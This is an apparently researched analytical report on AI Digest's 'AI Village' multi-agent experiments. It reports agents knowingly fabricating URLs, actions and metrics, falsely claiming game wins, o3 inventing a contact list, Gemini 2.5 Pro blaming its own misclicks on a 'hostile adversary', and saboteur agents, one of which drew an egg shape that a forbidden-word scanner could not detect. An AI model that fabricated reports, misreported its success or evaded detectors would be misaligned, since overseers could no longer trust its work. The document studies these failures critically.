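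It may have been sensible for the other agents to trust o3, depending on what each remembered about it. AI Digest's *o3*, an AI-written profile, credits the agent with setting up the donation tracker for the first fundraiser and creating Google Forms. An agent that had used those files had reason to expect that a list from o3 would exist. By June, though, o3 had invented a budget and a phone, and viewers had pointed out that the agents had no budget.

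The Village's records could partly settle whether "sycophantic" is a fair description of what Sonnet did. It is fair if Sonnet's reasoning shows that it realised there was no list and made the file anyway to satisfy o3. If Sonnet misread the request as an order to create a file, it had no disagreement to suppress. AI Digest's recap supports the second explanation, at least for this step. According to the recap, Sonnet took "look up the list" as an instruction to create one.

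An experiment could separate the remaining explanations. AI Digest can start side Villages, so it could replay the moment of o3's request many times and change one detail in each version. If acceptance fell, the detail would point to a cause:

| Change to the scene | What a fall in acceptance would suggest |
|---|---|
| o3 says that the list is in a folder every agent can open | The agents had believed the claim because they could not check it |
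| Every later mention of the list notes that it comes from o3 | They had counted repeats of one claim as separate confirmations |
| The agents' memories record o3's invented budget and phone | They had trusted o3 on an incomplete record |
| A newcomer makes the same request in place of the event's leader | They had deferred to o3's position |

If the agents still accepted the claim in all four versions but expressed doubts in their private reasoning, sycophancy would be the best remaining explanation.

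Agents can also give up true beliefs too easily. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of one confusing day in the Village, describes a Claude Opus agent that remembered replying to a comment on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it couldn't find the comment. When Opus looked, the site opened an empty reply form instead of the existing comment, and Opus declared "a confirmed hallucination". The contact list lasted so long partly because the agents made the opposite mistake and trusted their memories over an empty file.

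### The search for stated intent

o3's inventions raised the question of whether Village agents ever lie on purpose. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that AI Digest had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing one "smoking gun", a case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then did. The AI Village newsletter published her review of the year ten weeks later, and by then AI Digest had looked systematically. It had gone through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The agents had reported web addresses that were fake or actions that they had never taken.

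The 64 cases amount to about one in every 1,700 summaries. They show that Village agents sometimes knowingly fabricate, and that people watching the Village day to day had probably missed it. But this ratio doesn't measure how often agents lie, because most steps in an agent's work, such as clicking a button, involve no claim to anyone. Calculating a rate of deliberate fabrication would require the number of false claims, which Tekofsky does not give. She also doesn't explain who or what read the summaries, what counted as an expression of intent, or whether a second reader agreed.

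Even a careful reader could have missed cases, because a summary can leave out the key sentence, and the agent's reasoning may never have contained one. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers for a puzzle game that the agents were promoting, its reasoning contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which describes the purpose of the numbers but not whether they were real. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists that autumn. Most of the emails contained false claims, but Tekofsky found no declared intention to lie or exaggerate behind them.

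The count would exclude most of the contact-list episode because an agent that has forgotten that its data is a placeholder doesn't intend to fabricate when it reports the data, and neither do the agents that believe it. At most, the review could have caught o3 making up the list or its hashes, and only if o3 had stated what it was doing. The count would also exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro's sincere reports of bugs that were really its own misclicks. A search for stated intent will not find sincere errors, though they can waste as much of a group's time as lies.

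### The removal of o3

AI Digest did not remove o3 over the contact list, and the agent stayed until 30 November 2025, more than five months after the search ended. By then it had been active for 520 hours and had posted 7,357 chat messages, about 14 an hour.

o3 behaved in similar ways during those months. It insisted that it owned an account on the survey site Typeform that belonged to Opus. When the agents had to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, o3 took charge of the tracking document and logged the others' progress instead of doing the tasks. Tekofsky sees a tendency to assume ownership, which made o3's inventions more disruptive because it kept taking on roles that the others had to rely on. While she was writing about its placeholders, o3 failed to find some data it wanted and wrote "synthetic" data into its memory. Her article came out on 21 November, nine days before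 o3 left.

Tekofsky says o3 was removed for "months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information". A retired agent can return with its memory intact, so if o3 returns, its memory will presumably still contain any false entries it had not corrected.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that a ban is a real remedy, but notes that it comes after the damage and applies only on the operator's own platform. One of the preventive measures it proposes is provenance on shared artefacts, a record of where each shared file came from. Such a record could have shown that Sonnet had created the contact list file minutes earlier, at o3's request and with nothing in it. An agent would still have had to read the record and give it more weight than its own notes. When viewers told the agents much the same thing in June, the agents did not give it more weight than their notes.

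## Coordination in the AI Village: a games contest and a failed experiment

In the contact-list episode, agents lost days by acting on what another agent told them. Two months later, in a contest to finish computer games, acting on other agents' messages seems to have raised some scores. It also made the scores a poor guide to which agent played best.

### The games contest

From 18 to 22 August 2025, seven agents had three hours a day to complete as many free online games as they could. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) reproduces the opening message, which said the agent that showed "the most impressive game-playing skills" would win. The message advised against games that need fast reactions, because the agents can act only once every few seconds.

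According to Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, no agent won a game. GPT-5 picked Minesweeper a minute after the start and played it all week, though its moves were probably no better than random. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper, then followed Claude Opus 4 to 2048. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles with the arrow keys, merging equal tiles into their sum, and tries to make a tile worth 2,048. The game suits agents that often misread the screen, since even random moves get fairly far. Opus reached a 256 tile, three doublings short of the goal.

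Sonnet's best score was 3,076 and Opus's was 3,036, or "one point higher" according to Binksmith. A one-point difference is impossible, because every merge in 2048 adds a multiple of four to the score. AI Digest's day-by-day record lists different scores, 2,944 and 2,704. In both versions, the agent that followed scored slightly higher than the one it followed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative in that record and counted several games as completed that Binksmith says were not. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won Mahjong Solitaire but never matched a pair of tiles. Claude Opus 4 announced a victory in Minesweeper when it had flagged only four of the ten mines.

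In her review of 2025, Tekofsky concludes that copying helped the agents. When one reported in the group chat that it was doing well at a game, others switched to that game and scored higher than they could have alone. AI Digest then repeated the contest without letting the agents share information in the chat, and they "just stuck with whatever game they landed on first". Tekofsky doesn't report how many times AI Digest repeated the contest, which models took part or what they scored. Without the scores, nobody outside AI Digest can check how much the copiers gained.

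The original contest offers only one good example of an agent gaining by copying another, Sonnet's move to 2048. Grok 4 copied GPT-5 and took up Minesweeper, but neither made any progress. A shared chat also doesn't determine whether an agent changes games. GPT-5 could read the chat but kept to its first choice, and Sonnet had already dropped four games before it joined Opus.

Copying could still raise scores and spoil the contest at the same time. An agent's score depends on which game it chooses and how well it plays. Suppose two agents play equally well, but one chooses a game in which they can each score 3,000 points and the other chooses one in which they can score only 500. If the second agent reads the first one's announcement and switches, both score 3,000. The average rises from 1,750 to 3,000, but the results no longer reflect the difference in their ability to find a suitable game.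 Researchers call it interference when one agent's result depends on which other agents are present and what they do.

Such copying would help a team that wants to finish as many games as possible, provided the announcements are true. An agent that believed Opus's claim to have won Minesweeper would have switched to Minesweeper, which no agent in the Village could play.

### An experiment with nothing to compare

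On 8 September 2025, AI Digest gave six agents two weeks, with about 30 working hours, to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents recruited 39 people, but discovered on the last day that they had left out a part the study needed to count as an experiment. *Research Robots* (Tekofsky, October 2025) describes how the agents passed work to one another.

The agents wanted to learn how far people trust an AI's recommendations. GPT-5 summarised ideas from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 and proposed a complete plan, which the others accepted. Opus then enlarged it. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design that varied three factors, with 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions. Opus said it needed 90 versions, which would be five scenarios for each condition. It also wanted 126 participants, or seven per condition.

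Grok 4 was supposed to plan what participants would see, but it could barely operate its computer, so Opus took over. On the fourth day a staff member, Zak, told the agents to stop planning and run something they could do with a computer and an internet connection. Staff also made them reconsider promises of payment, confidentiality and ethics approval that they couldn't keep. Tekofsky thinks the agents lost track of the goal while cutting the plan down. They ended up merging the recruitment form with the experiment.

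Opus wrote the survey, which asked for the last digit of each participant's year of birth. The agents had planned to use this digit to assign people to the 18 conditions, but Opus never built the assignment step. Gemini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus then tested the survey. Opus calculated statistics from these three responses and decided that the sample was biased, because all the participants were young and had declined to state their gender. It did not notice the missing conditions until it exported the final data on the last afternoon.

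Tekofsky's review of the year says the study lacked a control condition, while *Research Robots* says the agents forgot the experimental condition. Both descriptions fit, because the survey didn't assign people to different treatments, so there were no groups to compare. Even with correct assignment, the full design would have had too few people, since 39 people across 18 conditions is about two per condition. The agents might still have learned something by using only two versions of the survey.

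The mistake looks like a failure of individual competence. Opus had developed the conditions, taken over planning the material, written the survey and analysed the responses, so the conditions weren't lost in a handoff between agents. They may have dropped out of Opus's notes between sessions, which its saved memories could show. Tekofsky's explanation is that the agents can design a good experiment and run a bad one, but lack the situational awareness to design one they can run.

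Coordination mattered because five other agents failed to catch the mistake. GPT-5 had made its own survey but never showed it to the others. Tekofsky found this survey much more sensible than Opus's, although it falsely promised payment and ethics review. GPT-5 spent most of the two weeks helping o3 with a list of 26 supposed software bugs. Gemini and Sonnet tested Opus's survey, but a tester in this kind of study normally sees only one version. To notice that there were no others, they would have had to compare what they had seen with each other or check the survey against the plan.

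If the group had checked its work, it would probably have found the error in time, though Opus would not have needed the group's help if it had been more careful. It is harder to tell from a single attempt whether the other agents also made Opus more careless by filling the two weeks with broken links and bug reports.

### The video game and the taskmaster

Opus worked for two weeks without anyone asking about its progress on the 18 conditions. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a magazine feature published by IIT Madras, describes an agent that asked for updates far too often. Fifteen agents were testing a video game they had built together when a GPT agent struggled to level up. DeepSeek responded by making itself the group's taskmaster and harshly demanding status updates every 30 seconds.

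The best match in the Village's own record is the week of 16 March 2026, when the agents tested a role-playing game they had just built. AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026) does not mention DeepSeek demanding updates. AI Digest had appointed a lead designer for each room on each of the first three days, but never chose DeepSeek.

The magazine's story could also match a text-based game from January. By then the agents had elected DeepSeek as their leader, so it would not have needed to appoint itself. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, Gemini 2.5 Pro flooded the chat that week, posting "I am waiting" every 45 seconds. The magazine may have mixed up the two weeks, or its story may be accurate, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both summaries and could easily have left out a short burst of messages.

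Other records make the story plausible. A chart of 16 agents in AI Digest's *GPT-5.2* ranks DeepSeek-V3.2 first for directing others, as it gave about one more instruction per hour than it received. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that during the census of AI agents in November 2026, DeepSeek kept posting "monitoring" messages until the two leaders asked it to stop, and posted eight more after the second request. However, a demand every 30 seconds would be 120 messages an hour, several times its average, so it can't have kept this up for long. Researchers with access to the Village's released transcripts could settle this by measuring the gaps between DeepSeek's messages.

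Frequent demands could disrupt work in the Village because agents there usually do what another agent asks. According to the same page on GPT-5.2, that model made 314 requests to other agents, which agreed to 92 per cent and followed through on 84 per cent. If DeepSeek's requests got a similar response, most of them would have interrupted another agent's work.

The agents had better ways to keep track of each other while building the role-playing game. They made 711 commits, or saved sets of changes, to shared code in nine days and required two reviewers for every proposed change, according to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026). As part of the goal, a die roll each morning secretly assigned some agents to smuggle references to eggs into the game. Only two references got through, one of them an egg shape that Claude Opus 4.6 drew using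 only numbers in the page's styling code, which a scanner for forbidden words could not detect.

In 2025 the agents had no such rule for the survey, which was in Opus's own account. Reviews did not prevent every problem in 2026. During the testing week, agents sometimes fixed the same bug at the same time. The game also passed thousands of automated tests before Binksmith played it and told the agents that he didn't find it fun.

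### Can one agent match the Village?

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost all the useful work on the human-subjects experiment. This lends some support to Tekofsky's remark that a lone agent typically did about as well as the whole Village. If two agents out of six do the work, removing the other four may make little difference. Tekofsky also suggests that the best agents may be more capable alone, because weaker ones sometimes derail them.

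Tekofsky doesn't specify how much time the lone agent had, and the remark's implications depend on it. At the end of 2025, 11 agents each worked four hours a day, for a daily total of 44 agent-hours. If the lone agent also worked four hours a day for the same number of days, it matched the group with one eleventh of the effort, and the other agents' work added almost nothing to the result. If it had the same total number of agent-hours, it would have needed eleven times as many days, so the group was about as productive per agent-hour and finished much sooner.

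The answer probably also varies with the goal. In the games contest, a lone agent could not have learned from another's success with 2048. An agent running a two-week experiment alone would not have been distracted by someone else's list of bugs, but it would also have had no one to recruit participants while it worked on the survey.

The agents tried to measure this themselves in May 2026, when AI Digest asked them to do original research. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) describes how a group of them compared three ways of finding bugs in code: one agent alone, an informal pair, and a team with fixed roles. The team had a proposer to suggest bugs, a skeptic to criticise the suggestions, a synthesizer to combine the results and a verifier to check them. All three arrangements got the same near-perfect score on the first tasks, so the agents switched to a harder one with ten bugs.

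The team then did 12.5 per cent worse than the lone agent, because the synthesizer lost information when it combined the others' work. The agents removed that role and tried again. This time the skeptic introduced factual errors, the proposer accepted them, and the gap stayed the same.

With so few sessions, the gap could be due to chance, and the agents were judging their own work. They also had trouble keeping the arrangements separate. In one session, the proposer posted its suspected bugs in the public chat, where the pair could read them, the second such leak that day. As in the games contest, one participant's findings affected another's score through a shared chat.

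### Forty-five agents and a forum

Anthropic has compared agents working together with agents working separately, and has published more of the numbers. In its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents searched for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents each had their own virtual machine, the same prompt and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents in parallel, each assigned a section of code to search.

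The results with Claude Mythos Preview are below. The amount of work is measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces.

| | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Anthropic considers the group with the forum and the independent agents comparable in tokens per flaw, counting only flaws in each project's core directories. The group appears three times as efficient when all flaws are counted, but the two sets of agents searched different code. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core directories, while the group could search wherever it expected to find flaws most easily. About half of the 266 flaws it found were outside the core.

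The group did gain something by working together, since its agents built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so Anthropic regards the methods as largely complementary. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the forum, because the agents that had it could also choose where to search. A third group with the same freedom but no forum would separate the two effects. AI Digest's re-runs without a shared chat had a similar purpose.

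In this task, an agent that missed a flaw did not delay the others. Coordination was harder when Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in shared code for 12 hours. In groups of 80, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but most never became part of the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of work on shared files. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

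All of these agents were Claudes, so agents can coordinate badly even when their models come from a single developer. Using one model can make coordination worse, because its copies tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents sharing a system that could run only a limited number of jobs flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 out of 2.4 million.

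Such similarity may also have affected the games contest. The three agents for which AI Digest gives 2048 scores were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. They may have ended up playing the same game partly because related models have similar preferences, and not only because they read about it in the chat. If AI Digest published which game each agent chose in the re-runs, readers could see whether the Claudes still picked the same one.

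## Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that its computer was broken

Agents in the Village often mistake their own errors for software faults, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most extreme example. In July 2025 it published a plea for help from a "trapped AI", and by June 2026 it had written a manifesto about a hostile intelligence at work in its computer. The computer mostly worked on both occasions. The agent had recorded its misclicks in its memory as system faults, and in later sessions it treated those entries as facts.

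### Two weeks to list a T-shirt

On 26 June 2025, AI Digest asked each of its four agents to open a merchandise store and compete for the highest profit. Gemini had already had trouble with its computer. During the break before the contest, according to a machine-written summary on AI Digest's timeline, it accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support and lost its Twitter account. It then spent three days debugging Firefox from the command line, until it fixed a fault in the interface.

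Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own account of the contest in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and AI Digest's staff added corrections. On the first day, the agent blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking a sign-up form, but the staff wrote that the password manager wasn't at fault. Once Gemini had an account with Printful, a company that prints goods to order, it reported that the "Publish" button didn't respond and that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to proceed. Later it reported that it couldn't reach its files and that its terminal, its browser and Gmail had all failed. According to the staff, the agent had caused most of these problems by clicking in the wrong place or filling in fields incorrectly. But the scaffold's terminal did malfunction at one point.

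Gemini took about a week to open its store and about eight more days to put a T-shirt in it. On 9 July, near the end of that time, it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post an article without registering. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* reproduces part of the text. The agent wrote that it couldn't contact the administrators and was falling behind because of "a fundamentally broken environment". But it had already emailed the Village's helpdesk and ignored the reply.

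Carrigan wonders whether this was the first well-documented case of a language model posting a public message without being directly told to. That seems unlikely, since Claude Opus 4 published more than 25 marketing articles on Telegraph during the same contest, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. Gemini's post stood out for what Gemini claimed about its own situation.

Two staff members, Zak and Larissa, stepped in the next day. Zak found that Gemini was misusing the tool that gives a button's exact position, so it was clicking on the wrong things. The agent resumed work after a full restart, and its T-shirt went on sale around the same time. Binksmith's message in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) shows that Gemini had four orders and a $22 profit when he checked the Printful accounts on 16 July, although the agent had thought nobody was buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 incorrectly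 wrote in its summary of the contest that Gemini never listed a product, perhaps because it relied on Gemini's complaints.

Zak's diagnosis had little lasting effect. On 17 July Gemini emailed the helpdesk about "critical" problems because Printful's "Continue" button did not work. A viewer explained that Gemini was trying to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them. In its account of the contest, Gemini repeated Zak's diagnosis and, a few sentences later, blamed "more bugs on other platforms".

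### How a misclick becomes evidence

Tekofsky attributes the agent's behaviour to its notes. Gemini logged repeated interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too.

Suppose the agent tries to publish a T-shirt but clicks just to the left of the button. The next screenshot shows an unchanged page, as it would if the button were broken. The agent concludes that the button is broken and writes "Publish button unresponsive" in its memory, without recording where it clicked, the one detail that could have revealed the mistake. The next session starts from a prompt that lists the broken button as a fact. When the agent misses a different button, a faulty system now seems the obvious explanation, and it records a second fault. By the third miss, it has two supposed faults to support its suspicion.

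Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows where this goes wrong:

new odds = old odds × P(failed click | faulty computer) ÷ P(failed click | working computer)

An agent that often misses its click targets will see failed clicks on a working computer almost as often as on a faulty one. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, so a failed click should hardly change its belief. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent wrongly treats failed clicks as three times as likely on a faulty computer, and that it starts out 10 per cent sure of a fault, or odds of 1 to 9. Three failed clicks raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and five raise them to 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. To correct the ratio, the agent would need to know how often it misses, which it can't learn from its notes if it logs every miss as a bug.

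As with the contact list, a later session can rely only on the notes. One true entry, such as the terminal fault, can make the false entries around it more credible.

The belief can then cause more failures. An agent that thinks a button is broken has no reason to aim at it more carefully. It looks for a way around the button, through another platform or an unfamiliar program, where it is likely to make new mistakes. It may also stop noticing evidence against the belief. Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes how Gemini began to see a nonexistent chat icon on its toolbar. When it clicked there, the calculator opened, and the agent called this the "chat-to-calculator bug". It then used the real chat to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

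Correcting the notes did not end the loop permanently. On 9 December 2025, the Village's 252nd day, Binksmith told the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini accepted this and wrote in its memory, under the title "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation", that the failures it had named, including an "Atlas of Friction", were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Six months later it believed it was fighting an adversary that did not exist. A note such as "I mistake my errors for bugs" gives an agent a reason to check, but it doesn't show whether the latest failed click missed its target, and the screenshot looks the same as before.

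It is also unclear how much Gemini believed its own reports. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that the reasoning shown to viewers had become relaxed, with phrases such as "easy peasy", and that it often attributed problems to misclicks. The agent nevertheless kept reporting bugs in its chat messages and memory. Gemini may have known about the misclicks and hidden them. Kozobarich and Horwitz think a smaller model may have been summarising Gemini's reasoning in its own voice, in which case the displayed thoughts reveal little about what Gemini concluded. The loop can continue either way, because a later session starts from whatever the agent put in its memory.

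### Which agents came to doubt their computers

According to Tekofsky, Gemini's claims about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz say these were mainly the Claudes. In their account, Gemini gave supposed faults technical names such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization", and the Claudes gradually stopped trusting what they saw and gave up on tasks they could have done. Agents suspected the staff of gaslighting them at various times, and once convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

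Gemini had the opportunity to influence the other agents. By September 2025 it had written more words and sent more messages than any of them, according to AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers*. But Kozobarich and Horwitz, who call their post "far from a rigorous or scientific document", don't say which Claudes changed or how often those agents had blamed software before.

Other agents could make the same mistake without Gemini's influence. On 30 June 2025, nine days before the plea, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to get past a "Create store" button that seemed broken. A viewer pointed out that the store name it had chosen was too long. Kozobarich and Horwitz credit Gemini with leading a week-long session in which the agents documented 26 bugs, but Tekofsky's report on the human-subjects experiment attributes a list of 26 bugs to o3. If both lists are the same, the list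 is poor evidence of Gemini's influence.

In September 2025 the agents neglected a debate tournament to document bugs, although Binksmith repeatedly told them to return to the debates. They couldn't reproduce 48 per cent of the bugs. Even the other 52 per cent may not have been real, since a second agent can "reproduce" a bug by making the same misclick. Agents that share a weakness can therefore appear to confirm each other's false reports even if they work independently.

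Researchers could use the Village's released transcripts to help tell whether the agents influenced one another or shared the same weakness. If a Claude agent wrote about "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization" after Gemini invented the name, it almost certainly got the idea from Gemini. Researchers could find when each agent first used a name like this and check whether the agent attempted fewer tasks afterwards.

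AI Digest's *Persuasion in the AI Village* singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The two seem to influence other agents differently, since DeepSeek ranks first for directing others and Gemini receives slightly more instructions than it gives. According to AI Digest's machine-written profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, other agents agreed to 97 per cent of Gemini's 155 requests and followed through on 86 per cent.

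This doesn't mean Gemini is unusually persuasive, because Village agents agree to most requests. Gemini itself agreed to 96 per cent of 450 requests from others. The figures also can't show how many agents believed Gemini's bug reports, because agreeing to do a task is different from accepting a claim about a computer.

### How other agents tried to help

The agents first tried to address the problem together in the week of 29 September 2025, when their goal was to give each other therapy for recurring issues. They wrote a "Mutual-Aid Playbook" and reminded each other to check where a supposed bug came from. Gemini also had a habit of posting near-identical messages while it waited for something. That week it stayed productively silent for more than 175 minutes, but the bug reports continued.

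By June 2026 Gemini blamed more than faulty software. Its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes, claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". For weeks it had been repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken". It was trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto there, and believed the adversary was blocking the installation.

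On 22 June Tekofsky made "Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!" the goal for the whole Village. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), she let the other agents operate Gemini's computer through a browser and told them to "remain true to what you think is logical and real". Fifteen agents gathered in one chat room. Gemini announced that it had got past the blockade with a well-chosen search phrase and would now dismantle the firewall.

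The others responded in quite different ways:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 | Strongly advised it not to touch the firewall |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Waited 30 seconds, then told it that there was no adversary |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Went to take over its computer without asking |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Suggested playing a game instead |
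| GPT-5.1 | Did not want to lose its progress in a game of its own |

Claude Opus 4.8 also noticed that everyone was talking at once and proposed that they wait for Gemini to answer. In its displayed reasoning, Gemini chose to work with the most "hesitant" agents, which suggests it was looking for allies as well as help.

Gemini changed its position after two simple tests. It successfully fetched a web page from the command line, then simulated a software installation, which finished without a network error. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections on Gemini's screen were normal for a firewall. Gemini retracted its theory of a hostile adversary, writing that the results "conclusively" disproved the blockade. The whole exchange took nine minutes, according to the AI Village newsletter.

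This correction was much quicker than the one in the contact-list episode, when agents resisted people's objections for days. Several conditions had changed besides who was doing the correcting, so the difference doesn't show that agents are better than people at correcting other agents. The helpers were newer models. They could see Gemini's screen, which agents in 2025 could not do, and GPT-5.4 often reported what was on it more accurately than Gemini did. The staff had also told the helpers that Gemini was struggling and that they should stick to what they thought was real. Agents that received Gemini's bug reports during an ordinary task had not been warned.

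Not all of the help was useful. Several agents typed into Gemini's terminal at once, and their keystrokes ran together into meaningless commands. DeepSeek offered Gemini a series of educational games about censorship roughly forty times, even after other agents had asked it to stop. Until Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected, DeepSeek also offered to write a manifesto about "The Unbroken Watch", the idea the other agents were trying to get Gemini to drop.

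Gemini's memory still contained the full correction a week later. Gemini went back to working on the Village's goals, though no more successfully than before, and the newsletter observes that "everything is now a bug". AI Digest's profile, which continues into November 2026, says, however, that the retraction didn't last long. Both accounts say that the agent kept blaming its tools. In November it reported that the search function in the agents' census project was "completely broken", and later conceded that its test was flawed. It also panicked twice after misreading a list and concluding that all its code repositories had vanished.

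Claude Opus 4.8 helped in a more practical way, by correcting and publishing Gemini's serial fiction. When Gemini began writing the fiction in July, its command line wasn't working, so it pasted chapters into the chat for Claude. The number of chapters passed 3,000 by mid-October. This arrangement got the work done, but it gave neither agent much reason to find out what was wrong with the command line.

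### The model or its history

Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would develop the same pattern, or whether the pattern depended on what this one happened to write down. She says in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* that agents in the Village can develop a persona by choosing what to remember, but that the models also start with their own personalities.

The failed corrections are the best evidence that a trait of the model contributed to the belief. In December 2025 and again in June 2026, Gemini wrote in its memory that its theories were wrong, and each time it went back to blaming its tools. If false memory entries were the only cause, replacing them should have helped for longer. However, a memory about a "Great Misinterpretation" still keeps the agent's attention on failure, and Gemini kept misclicking, so it always had new failures to explain.

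Reports from outside the Village are of limited use in explaining the agent's belief. Android Authority reported that Google blamed an "infinite looping bug" for self-critical messages Gemini had sent users. This suggests that Gemini can get stuck in negative statements without months of notes. But those messages criticised Gemini itself, while the agent in the Village mostly blamed its computer.

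Gemini 3 Pro, which joined the Village later with its own memory, offers a partial comparison. Tekofsky reports that it persists through setbacks without expressing distress. Kozobarich and Horwitz consider it more competent than its predecessor but just as suspicious. When Binksmith said that Gemini models were especially likely to mistake their errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. The evidence pointed to operator error. The agent then wrote in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself, without mentioning Binksmith. During a chess tournament, it seemed to believe that a human was operating its computer and slowing down for lack of coffee.

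Gemini 3 Pro's calmer behaviour doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro's problem came from its memory, because Gemini 3 Pro is a different model and has fewer failures to explain if it clicks more accurately. Its suspicion also doesn't prove that the two models share a trait, since it joined a group in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been announcing bugs for months. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes a third Gemini with nearly the opposite fault: it tends to report success too early.

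The evidence that the agent's history shaped its belief is strongest for the belief's content. Many agents blamed software for their mistakes, but repeating a slogan for weeks and keeping a catalogue of named failures both require memory that carries over between sessions. A guest post on AI Digest calls the agent "a Natural Case Study of Compounding Misalignment", and "compounding" fits the way one memory entry supported the next. The model may have already tended to blame the computer, and this tendency may have grown into a theory through its memory. The case can't confirm this, because nobody ran the same model without the memory or another model with the same memory.

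An experiment could do both. Four agents would work alone on the same tasks, with no bug reports from others to influence them. Since some models misclick more than others, the experimenters would give all four the same failures. Some would look like missed clicks and others would be real faults. The measure would be how often an agent blamed the system for a failure that the system had not caused. The possible causes predict different results:

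| Agent | If the model is the cause | If the memory is the cause | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, empty memory | Often blames the system | Rarely | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, its own memory | Often | Often | Often |
| Another model, empty memory | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Another model, Gemini's memory | Rarely | Often | Rarely |

Each combination would need many runs. The experimenters would also have to remove Gemini's name from the memory given to the other model, or that model might treat the notes as somebody else's opinion.

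To test whether a fresh Gemini would gradually come to the same belief through its own memory entries, AI Digest would have to start several copies with empty memories and leave them running for weeks. If nearly all of them listed bugs of their own, the history would itself be a product of the model. If only one or two did, chance events such as the terminal fault would matter more. AI Digest has already run side Villages with fresh memories, and its dataset includes the agents' past memory entries. However, the experiment is possible only while Google keeps Gemini 2.5 Pro available.

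## Tests of whether agents believe one another

Nobody counted how many agents believed or ignored Gemini 2.5 Pro's bug reports. To measure whether agents believe one another, researchers need claims they already know to be true or false, and a record of which agents accepted each one. In March 2026, AI Digest ran a game of deception in the Village that partly met these conditions. Several research groups have met them fully, but mostly with agents that answer short questions.

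### The saboteur game

The game was the egg-smuggling contest that twelve Village agents played while building their role-playing game. Rolling a 1 in the morning made an agent a saboteur for that day, and the agents could call four meetings a day to vote out a suspect until the next morning. Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, which the AI Village newsletter published on 25 March, names six agents that took a turn as saboteur:

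| Agent | What it did as saboteur |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failed on its first try, then drew an egg shape that nobody noticed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refused at first, later got a reference past the others |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused at first, later tried and got caught |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Got caught after defending the addition of omelettes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Announced its plan in the group chat and got caught |
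| GPT-5.1 | Planned to write the egg scanner itself, then held back; also got caught |

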